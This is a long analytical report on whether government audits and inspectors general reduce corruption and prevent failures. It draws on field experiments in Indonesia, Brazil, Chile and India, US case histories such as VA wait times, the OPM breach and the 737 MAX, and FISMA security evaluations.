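The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of their findings were procedural, as Light would have predicted. Half the villages kept their spending ledger incorrectly, 38% had not followed the purchasing procedure and 17% lacked receipts. Such findings seldom prove theft, which Olken thinks is one reason so much money still went missing even when an audit was certain. But procedural problems can be a sign of missing money. The engineers found 5.5 percentage points less money missing when the auditors' administrative score for a village was one standard deviation better.

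Some of the corruption may also have changed form. The auditors checked the books and the road, but not who got the jobs. In villages facing a certain audit, the project head's relatives became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, when only 30% of all households had any. Olken thinks nepotism is the likelier explanation, although a nervous project head might hire relatives because he trusts them to work hard. Even so, he estimates that the audits produced a net benefit of about $245 per village, after costs of about $500 that include the economic cost of the taxes to pay for them. Most of the benefit depends on his assumption that roads built with more material last longer.

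Brazil's federal comptroller has run a similar test on a national scale. Since 2003 it has selected municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to check how they used federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those audited for the first time. The earlier audit reduced the number of corrupt acts that auditors found by 7.9%. It also raised the chance of a later police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20%, though from a low base. In the paper's model, mayors' fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption. News of audits also had an effect, with each audit of a neighboring municipality associated with a 7.5% fall in corruption in places that had AM radio.

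The comptroller's auditors record mismanagement, such as incorrectly completed forms and badly stored food or medical equipment, separately from corruption. Avis and colleagues found no evidence that an earlier audit reduced mismanagement. They estimate a fall of about 2%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 6%, so a reduction as large as the one in corruption remains possible.

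The Brazilian result relies on the auditors' own counts of corrupt acts, so mayors might simply have learned to hide them. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it. They also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig in which the comptroller warned 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. Together with Olken's road experiment, these results make a good case that a credible threat of an audit deters theft.

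### Less theft, and perhaps less care

A health program that loses less money to theft does not necessarily treat more patients. Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros asked in 2016 whether Brazil's audits had harmed public services. Their abstract, reproduced in DemocracySpot's *Could Corruption Be Good For Your Health?* (2016), warns that if the chance of a kickback motivates officials to arrange public services, removing it may leave them little reason to arrange them. According to Avis and colleagues' summary, corruption in health spending fell by 5.4% in municipalities next to an audited one.

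Lichand and Fernandes (2019), in *The Dark Side of the Contract*, examined the side effects in more detail using records of individual government contracts in the state of São Paulo from 2011 to 2015. Spending fell by as much as 29% in contracts where the purchasing municipality had experienced an audit but the supplier had not. Spending rose by as much as 23% where the supplier had experienced an audit elsewhere but the municipality had not. Suppliers seem to have shifted their sales to municipalities where officials were still willing to buy.

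If corrupt suppliers move from audited towns to unaudited ones, the unaudited towns get worse and the audited ones look better by comparison. If Lichand and Fernandes had ignored this movement, they would have concluded that past audits cut the probability of inflated bills by about 6% in programs funded by federal and state transfers. When they accounted for it, they estimated that audits raised the probability by 0.65%, which is close to no effect.

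They also report that municipalities had fewer hospital beds per person, lower immunization coverage and more preventable deaths after audits within 75 kilometers in the previous year. Fear of making mistakes may be part of the reason. The comptroller had also assigned training at random to some municipalities, and officials there made fewer billing errors without cutting their spending. This is consistent with untrained officials avoiding purchases in case an honest mistake made them look corrupt. Lost opportunities for bribes also seem to have played a part.

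Other researchers find the opposite effect on deaths. Ramos, Nichter and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Anti-Corruption Audits on Early-Life Mortality*, conclude that the same lottery audits improved young children's survival. *The effects of corruption on healthcare outcomes of Brazilian municipalities*, which covers audits from 2006 to 2018, reports fewer fetal deaths in poorer municipalities. The conflicting findings could both be right if officials stop buying in the months after a nearby audit and spend more honestly later, but that is a guess. It is still unclear whether Brazil's audits improve or worsen health.

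### How a checklist drove Chilean buyers away from auctions

Chilean public bodies can buy goods through an open auction, where any qualified firm may bid, or through a direct contract with a supplier they pick. The government had been urging them to use auctions more. The comptroller's office audited whether they followed the purchasing rules, and its leaders expected the audits, if anything, to encourage auctions.

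In 2011 and 2012 the comptroller gave each body a secret score for its importance, based mainly on size, and used cutoffs in the score to help decide which medium-risk bodies to audit. A body just above a cutoff resembled one just below it but was 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to get an audit. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) compared the two groups, a method known as regression discontinuity.

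Bodies just above the cutoff spent 6.9 to 8.9 percentage points less of their money through auctions and 6.1 to 7.7 points more through direct contracts. More than half of the increase in direct contracts came from those that officials justified as emergencies, a claim that auditors can't easily check afterwards. The effect of an actual audit must be larger, because being just above the cutoff led to an audit for only about one more body in six. Adjusting for this implies that an audit reduced the share spent through auctions by 38 to 49 points. Gerardino and colleagues warn against relying on that figure, because the cutoff changed the chance of an audit too little for a precise estimate.

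To find out why auctions became less common, the researchers persuaded the comptroller to run extra audits in 2015 and record every check. The audits covered 105 contracts at 18 randomly selected public bodies. The third row of the table is the second row divided by the first.

| Average per contract | Auction | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 51 | 19 |
| Infractions found | 4.5 | 1.8 |
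| Infractions per 100 checks | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of a formal follow-up investigation | 24% | 12% |

Officials broke the rules about equally often per check under both procedures. Auctions produced more infractions because they gave auditors more to check. An official's expected cost from an audit is roughly

a × n × p × c

where a is the chance that auditors examine the contract, n is the number of checks, p is the chance that a check finds an infraction, and c is what each infraction costs the official. If a, p and c are the same for both procedures, an auction costs the official 51/19, or about 2.7 times as much as a direct contract. An official can reduce that cost by taking more care, which lowers p, or simply by choosing a direct contract, which lowers n. The second option takes less work.

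The gap between auctions and direct contracts hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the product and the price. Those controls matter because the two might differ in other ways, for example if officials hold auctions for more complicated purchases. About 90% of the extra checks concerned the award of the contract, where the two procedures differ most, and few concerned its execution, where they are similar.

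The explanation also requires that infractions harm the officers who commit them. In a survey of 213 purchasing officers, two thirds thought an infraction was very likely to lead to a reprimand, but fewer than a fifth thought the same of dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties. Overall, 73% rated the consequences as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. Only 27% of the officers contacted replied, but they closely resembled the rest in sex and experience.

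The checklist explanation fits better than the two alternatives Gerardino and colleagues considered. One is that officials expected no auditors the next year, but the chance of another audit did not fall, and few officers believed it would. The other is that the audit left officials too busy to hold auctions, but the median officer spent only five hours on it. A limitation of the checklist evidence is that the bodies that changed their behavior were audited in 2011 and 2012, while the detailed record of checks comes from different bodies three years later, though the comptroller had not changed its checklist in between.

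New, large and out-of-region suppliers won fewer contracts after the shift. Prices also rose by 10% to 15%, but only for products that were sold in clear units, such as liters or kilograms, and for which officials had moved away from auctions the most. Products with clear units make up about 2% of spending, and the higher prices may reflect better quality. Other studies that Gerardino and colleagues cite find that giving buyers more discretion can improve both cost and quality, particularly in capable governments. The audits clearly pushed officials away from what the government wanted, but it is less certain how much the public lost.

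The formula also suggests remedies. Auditors could check 19 randomly chosen steps of each auction, which at the same error rate would yield about 1.7 infractions, close to the 1.8 for a direct contract, though they would miss some errors. Alternatively, they could examine more direct contracts and check carefully whether the claimed emergency was real.

### Does compliance oversight breed proceduralism?

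The Niskanen Center argues that oversight bodies focus so much on compliance and failure that they push agencies toward "unswerving proceduralism" and away from sensible risks. Its example is a patient with a broken foot who drove himself to a veterans' hospital and phoned from ten feet outside the door, asking for help getting in. The person who answered told him to call 911 and pay for transport, which was the correct procedure. The rule defeated its purpose in this case, but the story is not evidence that auditors had anything to do with it.

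Unlike the anecdote, the evidence from Chile is causal, but it supports only part of the argument. Compliance audits did pull officials away from their agencies' goals. But they also led Chilean buyers to hold fewer auctions, the most regulated way to buy, when buyers would have held more if the audits had simply made them follow procedure more closely.

Both cases make sense if officials try to give auditors as little as possible to find. A hospital telephone operator with only one approved procedure can best avoid criticism by following it exactly. A purchasing officer with a choice of procedures can pick the one with fewer steps. Brazilian officials who feared mistakes could also buy less. Proceduralism is therefore one possible response to compliance auditing, and the likely one where officials have the least choice.

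This complicates the Niskanen Center's advice that public servants should, when possible, have more freedom to design their own solutions. In Chile, that freedom allowed officials to avoid auctions. An experiment in Pakistan, reported in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020), had a more encouraging result. It shifted power over purchases from monitors, who had to approve them, to the purchasing officers. Prices fell by 9% without a loss of quality, and fell further where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Performance bonuses had little effect, except under monitors who did not cause delays.

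More freedom helped where a slow monitor was the obstacle. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, concludes that elaborate checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. US inspectors general already work mostly after the fact and do not approve agencies' purchases. The Pakistani result is therefore a weak argument against inspectors general and a better one against layers of prior approval inside agencies.

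Whether an audit does harm depends on what the auditors check. The Niskanen Center suggests that auditors who find that an official broke a rule should ask how binding the rule was and whether the rule itself is the problem. The Chilean evidence supports also asking whether the official would have escaped criticism by choosing a worse option with less paperwork.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

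Unlike these experiments, one in India varied the auditors' independence. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

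For two years, Duflo and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors for some of the plants, so that auditors had a reason to report accurately. The auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants. The plants also reduced their emissions. Because the experiment changed several parts of the arrangement together, we can't tell from the overall result which part mattered most.

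The Indian auditors were supposed to report technical measurements of emissions, but an auditor can misreport a measurement as easily as a check of written records if the organization being audited decides whether to rehire her. The experiment gives some reason to worry about the smaller US agencies whose heads can remove their inspectors general. However, a plant that hires its auditor for each job has far more influence over the auditor than an agency head has over an appointed inspector general with legal duties to Congress.

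### The dismissals of January 2025

In January 2025 the President dismissed at least 17 inspectors general at once. The dismissals resemble a natural experiment, since the offices' output might be expected to drop afterwards if the inspectors general's leadership had a large effect on it. From fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025, CIGIE's total for funds put to better use fell by 13% and its total for questioned costs fell by 16%, but investigative receivables and recoveries rose by 12%.

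We can learn almost nothing about the effect of the dismissals from these figures. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, so nearly a third of it had passed before the dismissals. Many audits published later in the year were already under way by then, and court orders and settlements often follow investigations that began years earlier. The totals also vary far too much from year to year to reveal a modest effect. Funds put to better use had fallen by almost two thirds the year before, when there was no mass dismissal.

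The first half of fiscal 2026 is more informative because more of the work began after the dismissals. The Partnership for Public Service found that cabinet departments' offices issued fewer reports in that half-year than in 2020–2024, with declines of 15% for audits and 25% for investigations. The offices had also lost 19% of their staff, which could explain most of the drop in reports regardless of who was in charge. The dismissals may have led some staff to leave, but the government was also shrinking its workforce generally.

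Two other things make the comparison with 2020–2024 difficult. The earlier years include a surge of work on pandemic aid, which would have tapered off under any leadership. A 43-day government shutdown also began on the first day of fiscal 2026 and took up almost a quarter of the half-year.

Comparing offices that lost their inspector general with offices that kept theirs would remove some of these problems, since a shutdown or a hiring freeze can affect both. But the President removed presidential appointees, mainly at large departments, while most of the inspectors general who stayed work at smaller agencies whose heads appoint them. The dismissals were therefore not random, and the two groups' output might have diverged even without them.

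Even an accurate count of reports could miss the main risk, which is that an acting inspector general who hopes for the permanent post might publish as many reports as her predecessor but avoid subjects that would embarrass the agency head. Drolc found that vacancies did not narrow the range of subjects, but that finding predates the dismissals, so it offers limited reassurance. Audits that the law requires every year, such as the one of the Defense Department's payment errors, would be a better test. An acting inspector general can't drop those subjects, so readers could compare how thoroughly the office examined them, and how bluntly it wrote, before and after January 2025.

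### How far the foreign results carry over

Audits probably deter misconduct in US agencies too, but by less. About a quarter of the money for the Indonesian roads went missing, and Avis and colleagues estimate that Brazilian municipalities diverted 30% of the audited funds. A US agency that loses far less to theft has less for auditors to prevent. The Indonesian villages also went from a 4% chance of an audit to near certainty. Large US agencies already have a permanent audit office, so an extra audit would change expectations much less.

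The evidence legally closest to the United States comes from Puerto Rico, a US territory. Avis and colleagues describe a study by Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, who compared municipalities whose audit reports came out just before an election with those whose reports came out after it. Publication before the election reduced corruption, but the effect had disappeared by later rounds of audits. Mayors in Puerto Rico could predict when the auditors would come, while those in Brazil could not, which may be why the improvement in Brazil lasted longer. If so, inspectors general would deter more with surprise visits than with audits on a known schedule.

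The distortion found in Chile may be more likely than the deterrence to occur in the United States. During the study period, Transparency International ranked Chile 20th and the United States 19th among the least corrupt of 176 countries. Gerardino and colleagues note that US federal and state audit guides also contain many more checks for competitive purchases than for direct ones. The mechanism requires only a checklist and officials who can choose between procedures. But nobody has measured it at a US agency, and American officials who have dealt with the same inspector general for years may have already adjusted to the checklist.

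None of the experiments tested dual reporting. The Indonesian, Brazilian and Chilean auditors came from outside the bodies they audited and did not answer to those bodies' leaders. An inspector general's staff know their agency better than outside auditors would, but they also have more reason to care what its head thinks of them. The experiments can't show whether the staff's knowledge or their concern for the head's opinion has the greater effect.

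These experiments also leave out most of what a performance audit is for. The auditors in Indonesia, Brazil and Chile mainly checked money, rules and whether work had been done, and those in India measured pollution against a legal limit. None of the experiments tested what happens when, for instance, an inspector general reports that a vaccination program reaches 55% of children and explains why the others do not come.

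## Agencies that failed after an inspector general had looked

None of the experiments covers a US agency heading for a serious failure under its own inspector general's oversight, so we turn to case histories. In four well-known cases, an agency failed after its inspector general had examined it, and in a fifth, the inspector general's own reports were wrong. For each case, we ask what the office had reported beforehand, what type of finding it was, what happened to the recommendations, and what then failed.

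### Waiting times at Veterans Affairs

In February 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments at the Department of Veterans Affairs' Phoenix hospital system. The department's inspector general had been reporting on waiting times since 2005.

The Secretary of Veterans Affairs requested the earliest of these reports, VA OIG's *Audit of the Veterans Health Administration's Outpatient Scheduling Procedures* (2005), to check whether schedulers followed procedure. The department measured a wait from the "desired date", when the patient or doctor wanted the appointment, to the date of the appointment. Auditors compared 1,104 appointments at eight facilities with the patients' medical records and found the wrong desired date in 41% of them. Most of these errors occurred because schedulers looked up the next free slot and entered its date as the one the patient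 wanted, so the system showed no wait. One veteran in Boston waited 472 days for an appointment, but the system recorded a wait of 0 days.

The audit was designed to check compliance, but it also revealed a performance problem: many veterans waited far longer than the department believed. The department agreed to all eight recommendations, which dealt almost entirely with compliance. They called for correct procedures, monitoring, training, a ban on informal waiting lists and a link between two computer systems. None addressed whether the clinics had enough doctors to see patients within the department's 30-day goal.

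Auditors returned in 2007, and Finn (2007), the office's head of auditing, presented the results to two House subcommittees in *Statement of Belinda J. Finn*. Of 700 appointments that the department had counted as meeting the 30-day goal, the records supported only 75%. Five of the eight recommendations from 2005 were still open, including one that the office had closed and then reopened because the department's monitoring had not worked. Senior officials now disputed the auditors' method, arguing that patients had often asked for later dates and that busy schedulers had not written this down. Finn accepted that this might explain some of the differences, but neither side could tell without the notes.

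The department then became more resistant, and in 2008 it rejected all nine recommendations from an audit of one regional network. VA OIG (2014) also counted nine recommendations from 2005 and 2007 that the department had accepted but not carried out by the 2008 follow-up. A 2008 investigation found that staff in Phoenix itself had altered appointments to hide waits of more than 30 days, and that some were still doing it.

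Six years later, VA OIG's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) reported that about 1,400 veterans in Phoenix were on the official waiting list for primary care and over 3,500 more were waiting but not on the list. The reviewers examined the records of 3,409 patients and identified 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not establish that late care had caused the deaths.

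The practice extended beyond Phoenix. In the department's own audit of 731 facilities, 13% of schedulers said someone had told them to enter a date other than the one the veteran wanted, according to Nextgov's *VA Schedulers Failed to Fully Use Wait List Software Created in 2002* (2014). In VA OIG's 2005 survey, 7% had said that managers directed or encouraged them to break scheduling procedures. The questions differed, so the figures don't show that the problem had grown, but it had continued through nine years of audits.

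One reason may be that the recommendations missed part of the cause. Managers were judged on waiting times. Finn had testified in 2007 that when managers at some facilities told schedulers to reduce waits, the schedulers took this to mean they should never put anyone on the waiting list. More training would not have helped a scheduler who knew the correct procedure and had a reason to avoid it. The 14-day waiting goal stayed in employees' performance contracts until after the scandal broke.

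### Unauthorized systems at the personnel office

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees, including background checks for security clearances. Before an agency runs a computer system, its staff are supposed to test the security controls, and a senior official must then authorize the system and accept the remaining risk. OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) reported that eleven major systems were running without a valid authorization. According to The Washington Times (2015), the eleven were among 47 systems, and OPM's director rejected the inspector general's advice to shut down those with lapsed authorizations.

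In 2015 OPM disclosed a breach that exposed the personal information of over 20 million people. A shutdown after the inspector general's November 2014 audit would have come too late to stop the theft of the background-check files, which the House oversight committee's 2016 inquiry dated to that summer. Earlier audits are a fairer test of the inspector general's effect on OPM. The inspector general had reported security problems since the end of the Bush administration, and OPM had made some progress before slipping back.

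The missing authorizations were a compliance finding. An expired authorization shows that nobody has checked the system's security recently. The inspector general later conceded, as quoted in FedScoop's *Audit*, that a system without an authorization may still be secure but is much more likely to contain unidentified weaknesses.

OPM's response after the breach shows why the distinction matters. Nextgov's *IG* (2015) reported that OPM's chief information officer had extended the expired authorizations in April 2015. Her office reasoned that OPM was modernizing its computers and would have to authorize everything again afterwards. The inspector general warned of "extreme risk", according to Federal News Network. OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2015) noted that up to 23 major systems lacked a valid authorization by November. OPM also had no complete inventory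 of its servers and databases. It soon abandoned the modernization project it had used to justify the delay.

In fiscal 2016 OPM began a "sprint" to authorize all its systems. The inspector general's staff reviewed the tests behind the new authorizations and concluded that the assessors had lacked the information to judge the risks, and that the testing of OPM's networks had probably missed vulnerabilities, according to GovConWire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017). OPM had therefore produced many of the missing documents without doing all the work they were supposed to certify, so an auditor who only counted valid authorizations would have recorded an improvement.

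### Boeing's approval of its own designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, so it lets approved manufacturers certify much of their own work. In 2011 DOT OIG reported that the FAA needed to more closely monitor the company employees who do this and to train its own engineers better. DOT OIG examined the arrangement again in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015).

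The auditors read two years of the FAA's reviews of five companies and found that about half of the 123 findings were minor, such as paperwork errors. The FAA had faulted one company for putting its marketing name on a technical document instead of its official name. Another case, about informal notes left in a project folder, took over a year to resolve. The FAA had reviewed only 16 of the 411 company employees who did certification work at suppliers' sites. One inspector responsible for nearly 400 people had checked the work of nine, but DOT OIG's statistician would have wanted almost 60 checked. The FAA had about 40 staff overseeing Boeing, but it had left their office out of its staffing model, so it did not know whether 40 was enough.

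DOT OIG found that FAA inspectors spent too much time on paperwork. This performance finding closely resembles Light's complaint about inspectors general themselves. DOT OIG recommended tools to direct FAA inspectors toward the highest risks, and the FAA agreed to introduce them by March 2017.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX 8 that same month. The aircraft had new flight control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the Democratic majority's staff in 2020, found that a Boeing engineer had questioned the reliance on one sensor during development and that the company had not adequately dealt with this and other concerns. The report called the FAA's certification review "grossly insufficient".

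DOT OIG found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An audit that checked only compliance with the process could therefore have passed the aircraft. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

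The tools promised for 2017 were still not in place in 2021. The inspectors general's public database still listed DOT OIG's *Develop and implement system-based evaluation criteria and risk-based tools* (2015) as an open recommendation in May 2024. It is hard to say whether the tools would have prevented the crashes. They might have drawn FAA engineers' attention to new flight control software. But ranking risks requires knowing what they are, and the FAA had misunderstood what MCAS did. DOT OIG's 2015 audit could not have corrected that misunderstanding, because it assessed the FAA's staffing and procedures, not the design of any aircraft.

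### The offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service, a bureau of the Interior Department, collected royalties from oil companies and also regulated the safety of their offshore drilling. In September 2008 Earl Devaney, the department's inspector general, described seven of his office's reports on the bureau to a House committee (*Testimony of Earl E. Devaney*, 2008). Four concerned leases, royalties and oil sales, and three concerned misconduct by employees, including accepting gifts from the industry. He recommended a stricter ethics program, a code of conduct and changing the reporting structure of the program that took royalties in oil instead of cash, where the misconduct was centered. He had also set up a small unit in Denver to monitor royalties.

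The department responded quickly. According to *Salazar*, a 2010 Interior Department press release, the Secretary issued new ethics standards in January 2009 and ended the royalty program. These reports were among the more successful an inspector general has produced, if judged by whether the agency acted.

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the worst offshore oil spill in U.S. history, according to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. None of the seven reports had been about drilling safety. A month after the explosion, the Interior Department's inspector general's office issued *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), about staff in Louisiana who had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies before 2007. Mary Kendall, Devaney's acting successor, said in *Testimony of Mary L. Kendall* (2010) that the office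 had found both weak programs and misconduct, and that the misconduct had received considerable press coverage.

The ethics findings were relevant to safety because an inspector who takes gifts from a company may go easy on it. Overwork can also weaken oversight, even when staff are honest. After the spill, the Secretary asked the inspector general to examine the bureau's safety work, and Interior Department OIG's *A New Horizon* (2010) describes what a joint team found in nine weeks. The New Orleans district was receiving ten more applications to modify wells each week than its engineers could process, and had a backlog of about 400. Engineers who took calls from drilling companies at night had no access to the well's records. Of 3,370 drilling permits approved in the Gulf since 2005, 20% included at least one exception to the usual requirements. Interviews suggested that engineers might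 be granting exceptions without proper justification, which was a particular concern in deep water.

The inspector general could have found some of this before the spill, because the New Orleans district's applications rose by 71% between 2005 and 2009. The 2010 team relied mainly on interviews, surveys and documents, so a lack of petroleum engineers would not necessarily have prevented similar work in 2008. However, 64 people took part in 2010, the Secretary wanted answers, and it was clear where to look. The inspector general also found no evidence that the workload had led to improper approvals. An earlier evaluation might have brought the district more engineers without preventing the well's failure.

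### Withdrawn praise for disaster responses

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general sent teams to disaster sites and published reports that praised the initial response of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of the department. The inspector general's office later withdrew 13 of the reports. In a 2019 review of its own conduct, the office found that the work had not met auditing standards and that a senior official had encouraged the teams to write favorable reports.

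The withdrawals show only that the auditors lacked the evidence to say FEMA had responded well to those 13 disasters, not that it had responded badly. Still, a false reassurance can do more harm than no report, since members of Congress who read that a response went well have less reason to ask about the next one. The case also shows a risk in asking inspectors general to publish more findings that programs work, since they may publish them without enough evidence. Chicago's auditors, by contrast, had gathered evidence for their favorable report on homeless encampments.

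### Not seen, seen as procedure, or not fixed

| Case | Reported beforehand | Type of finding | What became of the recommendations | What failed | How oversight fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Inaccurate waiting times, from 2005 | Compliance and performance | Accepted, but five of the first eight open in 2007; nine others rejected in 2008 | Over 3,500 veterans waiting in Phoenix were not on the official list | Seen, treated largely as procedure, and not fixed |
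| Personnel office | 11 systems without valid authorization | Compliance | Director refused a shutdown; later authorizations rested on weak tests | Theft of data on over 20 million people | Seen largely as procedure, and not fixed |
| Aviation regulator | Inspectors not focused on the highest risks | Performance | Accepted in whole or part; risk-based tools years late | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Weak oversight seen and not fixed; software flaw not seen |
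| Offshore drilling regulator | Royalty problems and staff misconduct | Mostly compliance | Ethics reforms made | Explosion and spill, 11 deaths | Safety weaknesses not seen |
| Homeland Security | FEMA responded well | Performance, without adequate evidence | – | The reports themselves | Any problems not seen |

Each of these failures calls for a different remedy. When auditors miss a problem, the office needs to audit other subjects or hire people with other skills. Interior's inspector general could have learned about the permit backlog by asking the engineers. Finding the flaw in MCAS would have required someone able to analyze flight control software.

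A problem that auditors see only as a matter of procedure is harder to recognize, because the inspector general's office can point to a report on the right subject. But the agency can satisfy the auditors by following the procedure, as OPM could by issuing authorizations. If the auditors had found that intruders could reach the background-check files, OPM would have had to keep intruders out. To show that the files were exposed, the inspector general's staff would have needed to test the systems themselves.

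More audits are unlikely to help when an agency already has an accurate warning and doesn't act on it. VA OIG lists 19 reports related to access and waiting times that it published before the Phoenix scandal. Dual reporting is supposed to deal with this situation, and it did inform Congress. In 2007, seven years before the scandal, Finn told Congress that the department's figures were unreliable and that most of the 2005 recommendations remained open, but Congress did not force a solution.

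### Why famous failures mislead

These cases make inspectors general look both perceptive and powerless, partly because of how people choose the cases. Investigators look for old warnings after a disaster, so they miss warnings that no disaster followed.

Studying only disasters can't show how often agencies ignore their inspectors general. Suppose inspectors general examine 1,000 programs and issue serious warnings about 200. Ten of those 200 later fail disastrously, as do eight of the other 800. A historian who studies only the 18 disasters will find that more than half followed a warning, and may conclude that agencies routinely ignore warnings. The study leaves out the 190 programs that received warnings and did not fail. Agencies may have fixed some of these programs in time, and others may never have been in danger, but the historian can't tell how many belong to each group.

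In the invented figures, 5% of programs with a warning fail, compared with 1% of the rest, so the warnings identify riskier programs. To find out whether acting on a warning helps, researchers would have to compare agencies that acted with similar agencies that didn't. Both groups would have to include all the agencies where nothing went wrong.

In the same week as OPM's 2014 audit, DOT OIG's *FISMA 2014* (2014) reported significant weaknesses in information security at the Transportation Department, which had 458 computer systems. That warning has been forgotten, but if the hackers had stolen 20 million records from Transportation instead, people would now cite it as the one officials ignored.

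Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Inspectors general publish so many reports that someone searching after a failure will often find one on a related subject. VA OIG compiled its list of 19 reports after the scandal, when it had an interest in showing that it had given warning. The list includes reports on unused appointments and on payments to outside doctors. One of the nine recommendations in the 2015 aviation audit, about risk-based tools, stands out now because of the crashes, but an FAA manager in 2015 would have seen it alongside requests for new labor codes and yearly reviews of training.

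### A case of harm that may have been averted

Documented cases in which an inspector general's finding prevented harm are hard to find, because someone has to record what would otherwise have happened. The best candidate among these five comes from Phoenix. In May 2014, three months before its final review, VA OIG published an interim report because it had found 1,700 veterans who were waiting for primary care but were not on the official list. They risked never getting an appointment, and the office recommended steps for the department to take immediately.

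The final review found 28 clinically significant delays among 3,409 patients, a rate of 0.8%. At that rate, very roughly 14 of the 1,700 unlisted veterans would have had a delay that mattered medically. The true number could well be lower, because the reviewers had included patients whose cases came to them through complaints and news reports, and because many veterans had other insurance and could see a doctor elsewhere. It could also be higher, because the rate covers delays only up to the time of the review, and veterans the department had lost track of might have waited much longer.

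The finding was unusually direct because VA OIG identified particular people who needed appointments, so the department could help them without first reforming its scheduling system. The whistleblowers who brought the allegations deserve part of the credit, and some of the veterans would probably have gotten an appointment anyway by calling again. To show how much harm the interim report prevented, VA OIG would have had to follow the 1,700 veterans and record how many received care because of the report, how soon, and what the doctors found.

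## Technical examinations by inspectors general, including audits of AI systems

Finding the weaknesses behind the personnel office breach or the 737 MAX crashes would have required testing a system or analyzing its design. Inspectors general sometimes do such work, most often in computer security. The law also requires them to grade every agency's security program each year, so we can compare a direct test with a more conventional audit of the same program.

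### The yearly security grades

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires an independent evaluation of each agency's information security every year. The inspector general's office or an outside auditor can do the work. *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, sets out the method. Evaluators answer 25 questions, called metrics, and rate the agency on a five-level scale for each. The last column of the table applies the scale to an invented department's password rules.

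| Level | The agency's policies and procedures | Example: passwords |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Nobody has formalized them | Each office does as it likes |
| 2. Defined | They exist on paper, but staff don't follow them consistently | Some bureaus ignore the written rule |
| 3. Consistently implemented | Staff follow them, but the agency lacks measures of whether they work | Every bureau enforces the rule |
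| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency measures how well they work and makes changes | The department tracks compliance and follows up exceptions |
| 5. Optimized | They are routine, and the agency updates them as threats change | The department revises the rule as attackers improve |

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) regards Level 4 as effective security. Evaluators average the scores in each area and then use their judgment. They may call a program effective below Level 4 if a lower level fits the agency's risks.

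Critics say that these evaluations grade paperwork, and the scale does mostly describe how an agency manages security. An agency reaches Level 4 by measuring its own effectiveness, so the value of the rating depends heavily on whether it measures the right thing. The invented department could find that every account complies with its password rule, even though the rule allows easily guessed passwords. An agency with strong defenses but no statistics would stay at Level 3. Averaging can also hide the one weakness an intruder may need, because four metrics at levels 5, 5, 5 and 1 average to Level 4.

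OMB has tried to move the evaluations away from compliance. The 2025 instructions encourage evaluators to consider the practical effect of weak controls, the results of security tests, and any incidents during the year. But four of the five metrics added in 2025 cover data inventories and cybersecurity profiles, strategy, and roles and responsibilities. Only the fifth, on monitoring the condition of the agency's equipment and software, comes close to examining the systems themselves.

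GAO found that 18 of 23 large agencies had ineffective information security programs in 2021 and 15 did in 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. Agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the metrics were not useful. HHS OIG reported that the Department of Health and Human Services' program was ineffective in 2025 for the sixth year in a row. OPM OIG (2025) rated the Office of Personnel Management at Level 2, the second-lowest level, a decade after its data breach. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fell to Level 2 the same year, and GRIP's *Fed OIG downgrades CFPB cybersecurity assessment to second-lowest level* gives missing documentation and lapsed system authorizations as key reasons.

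Some agencies pass. EPA OIG (2026) rated the Environmental Protection Agency at Level 4 overall and on 19 of the 25 metrics. Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) found an effective program at a small body that funds restoration work after the BP oil spill. A small organization has fewer systems to document and measure, so size may explain part of the difference in grades.

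Evaluators do find real weaknesses, despite the criticism that they focus on paperwork. DOI OIG's *Independent Auditors’ Performance Audit Report on the U.S. Department of the Interior* (2022) contains a fiscal 2021 evaluation by the accounting firm KPMG. Many of its 60 recommendations concern outdated plans and missing forms. But KPMG also found bureaus that had not fixed serious vulnerabilities on time, and systems without backups, which put data at risk whether or not a rule requires backups.

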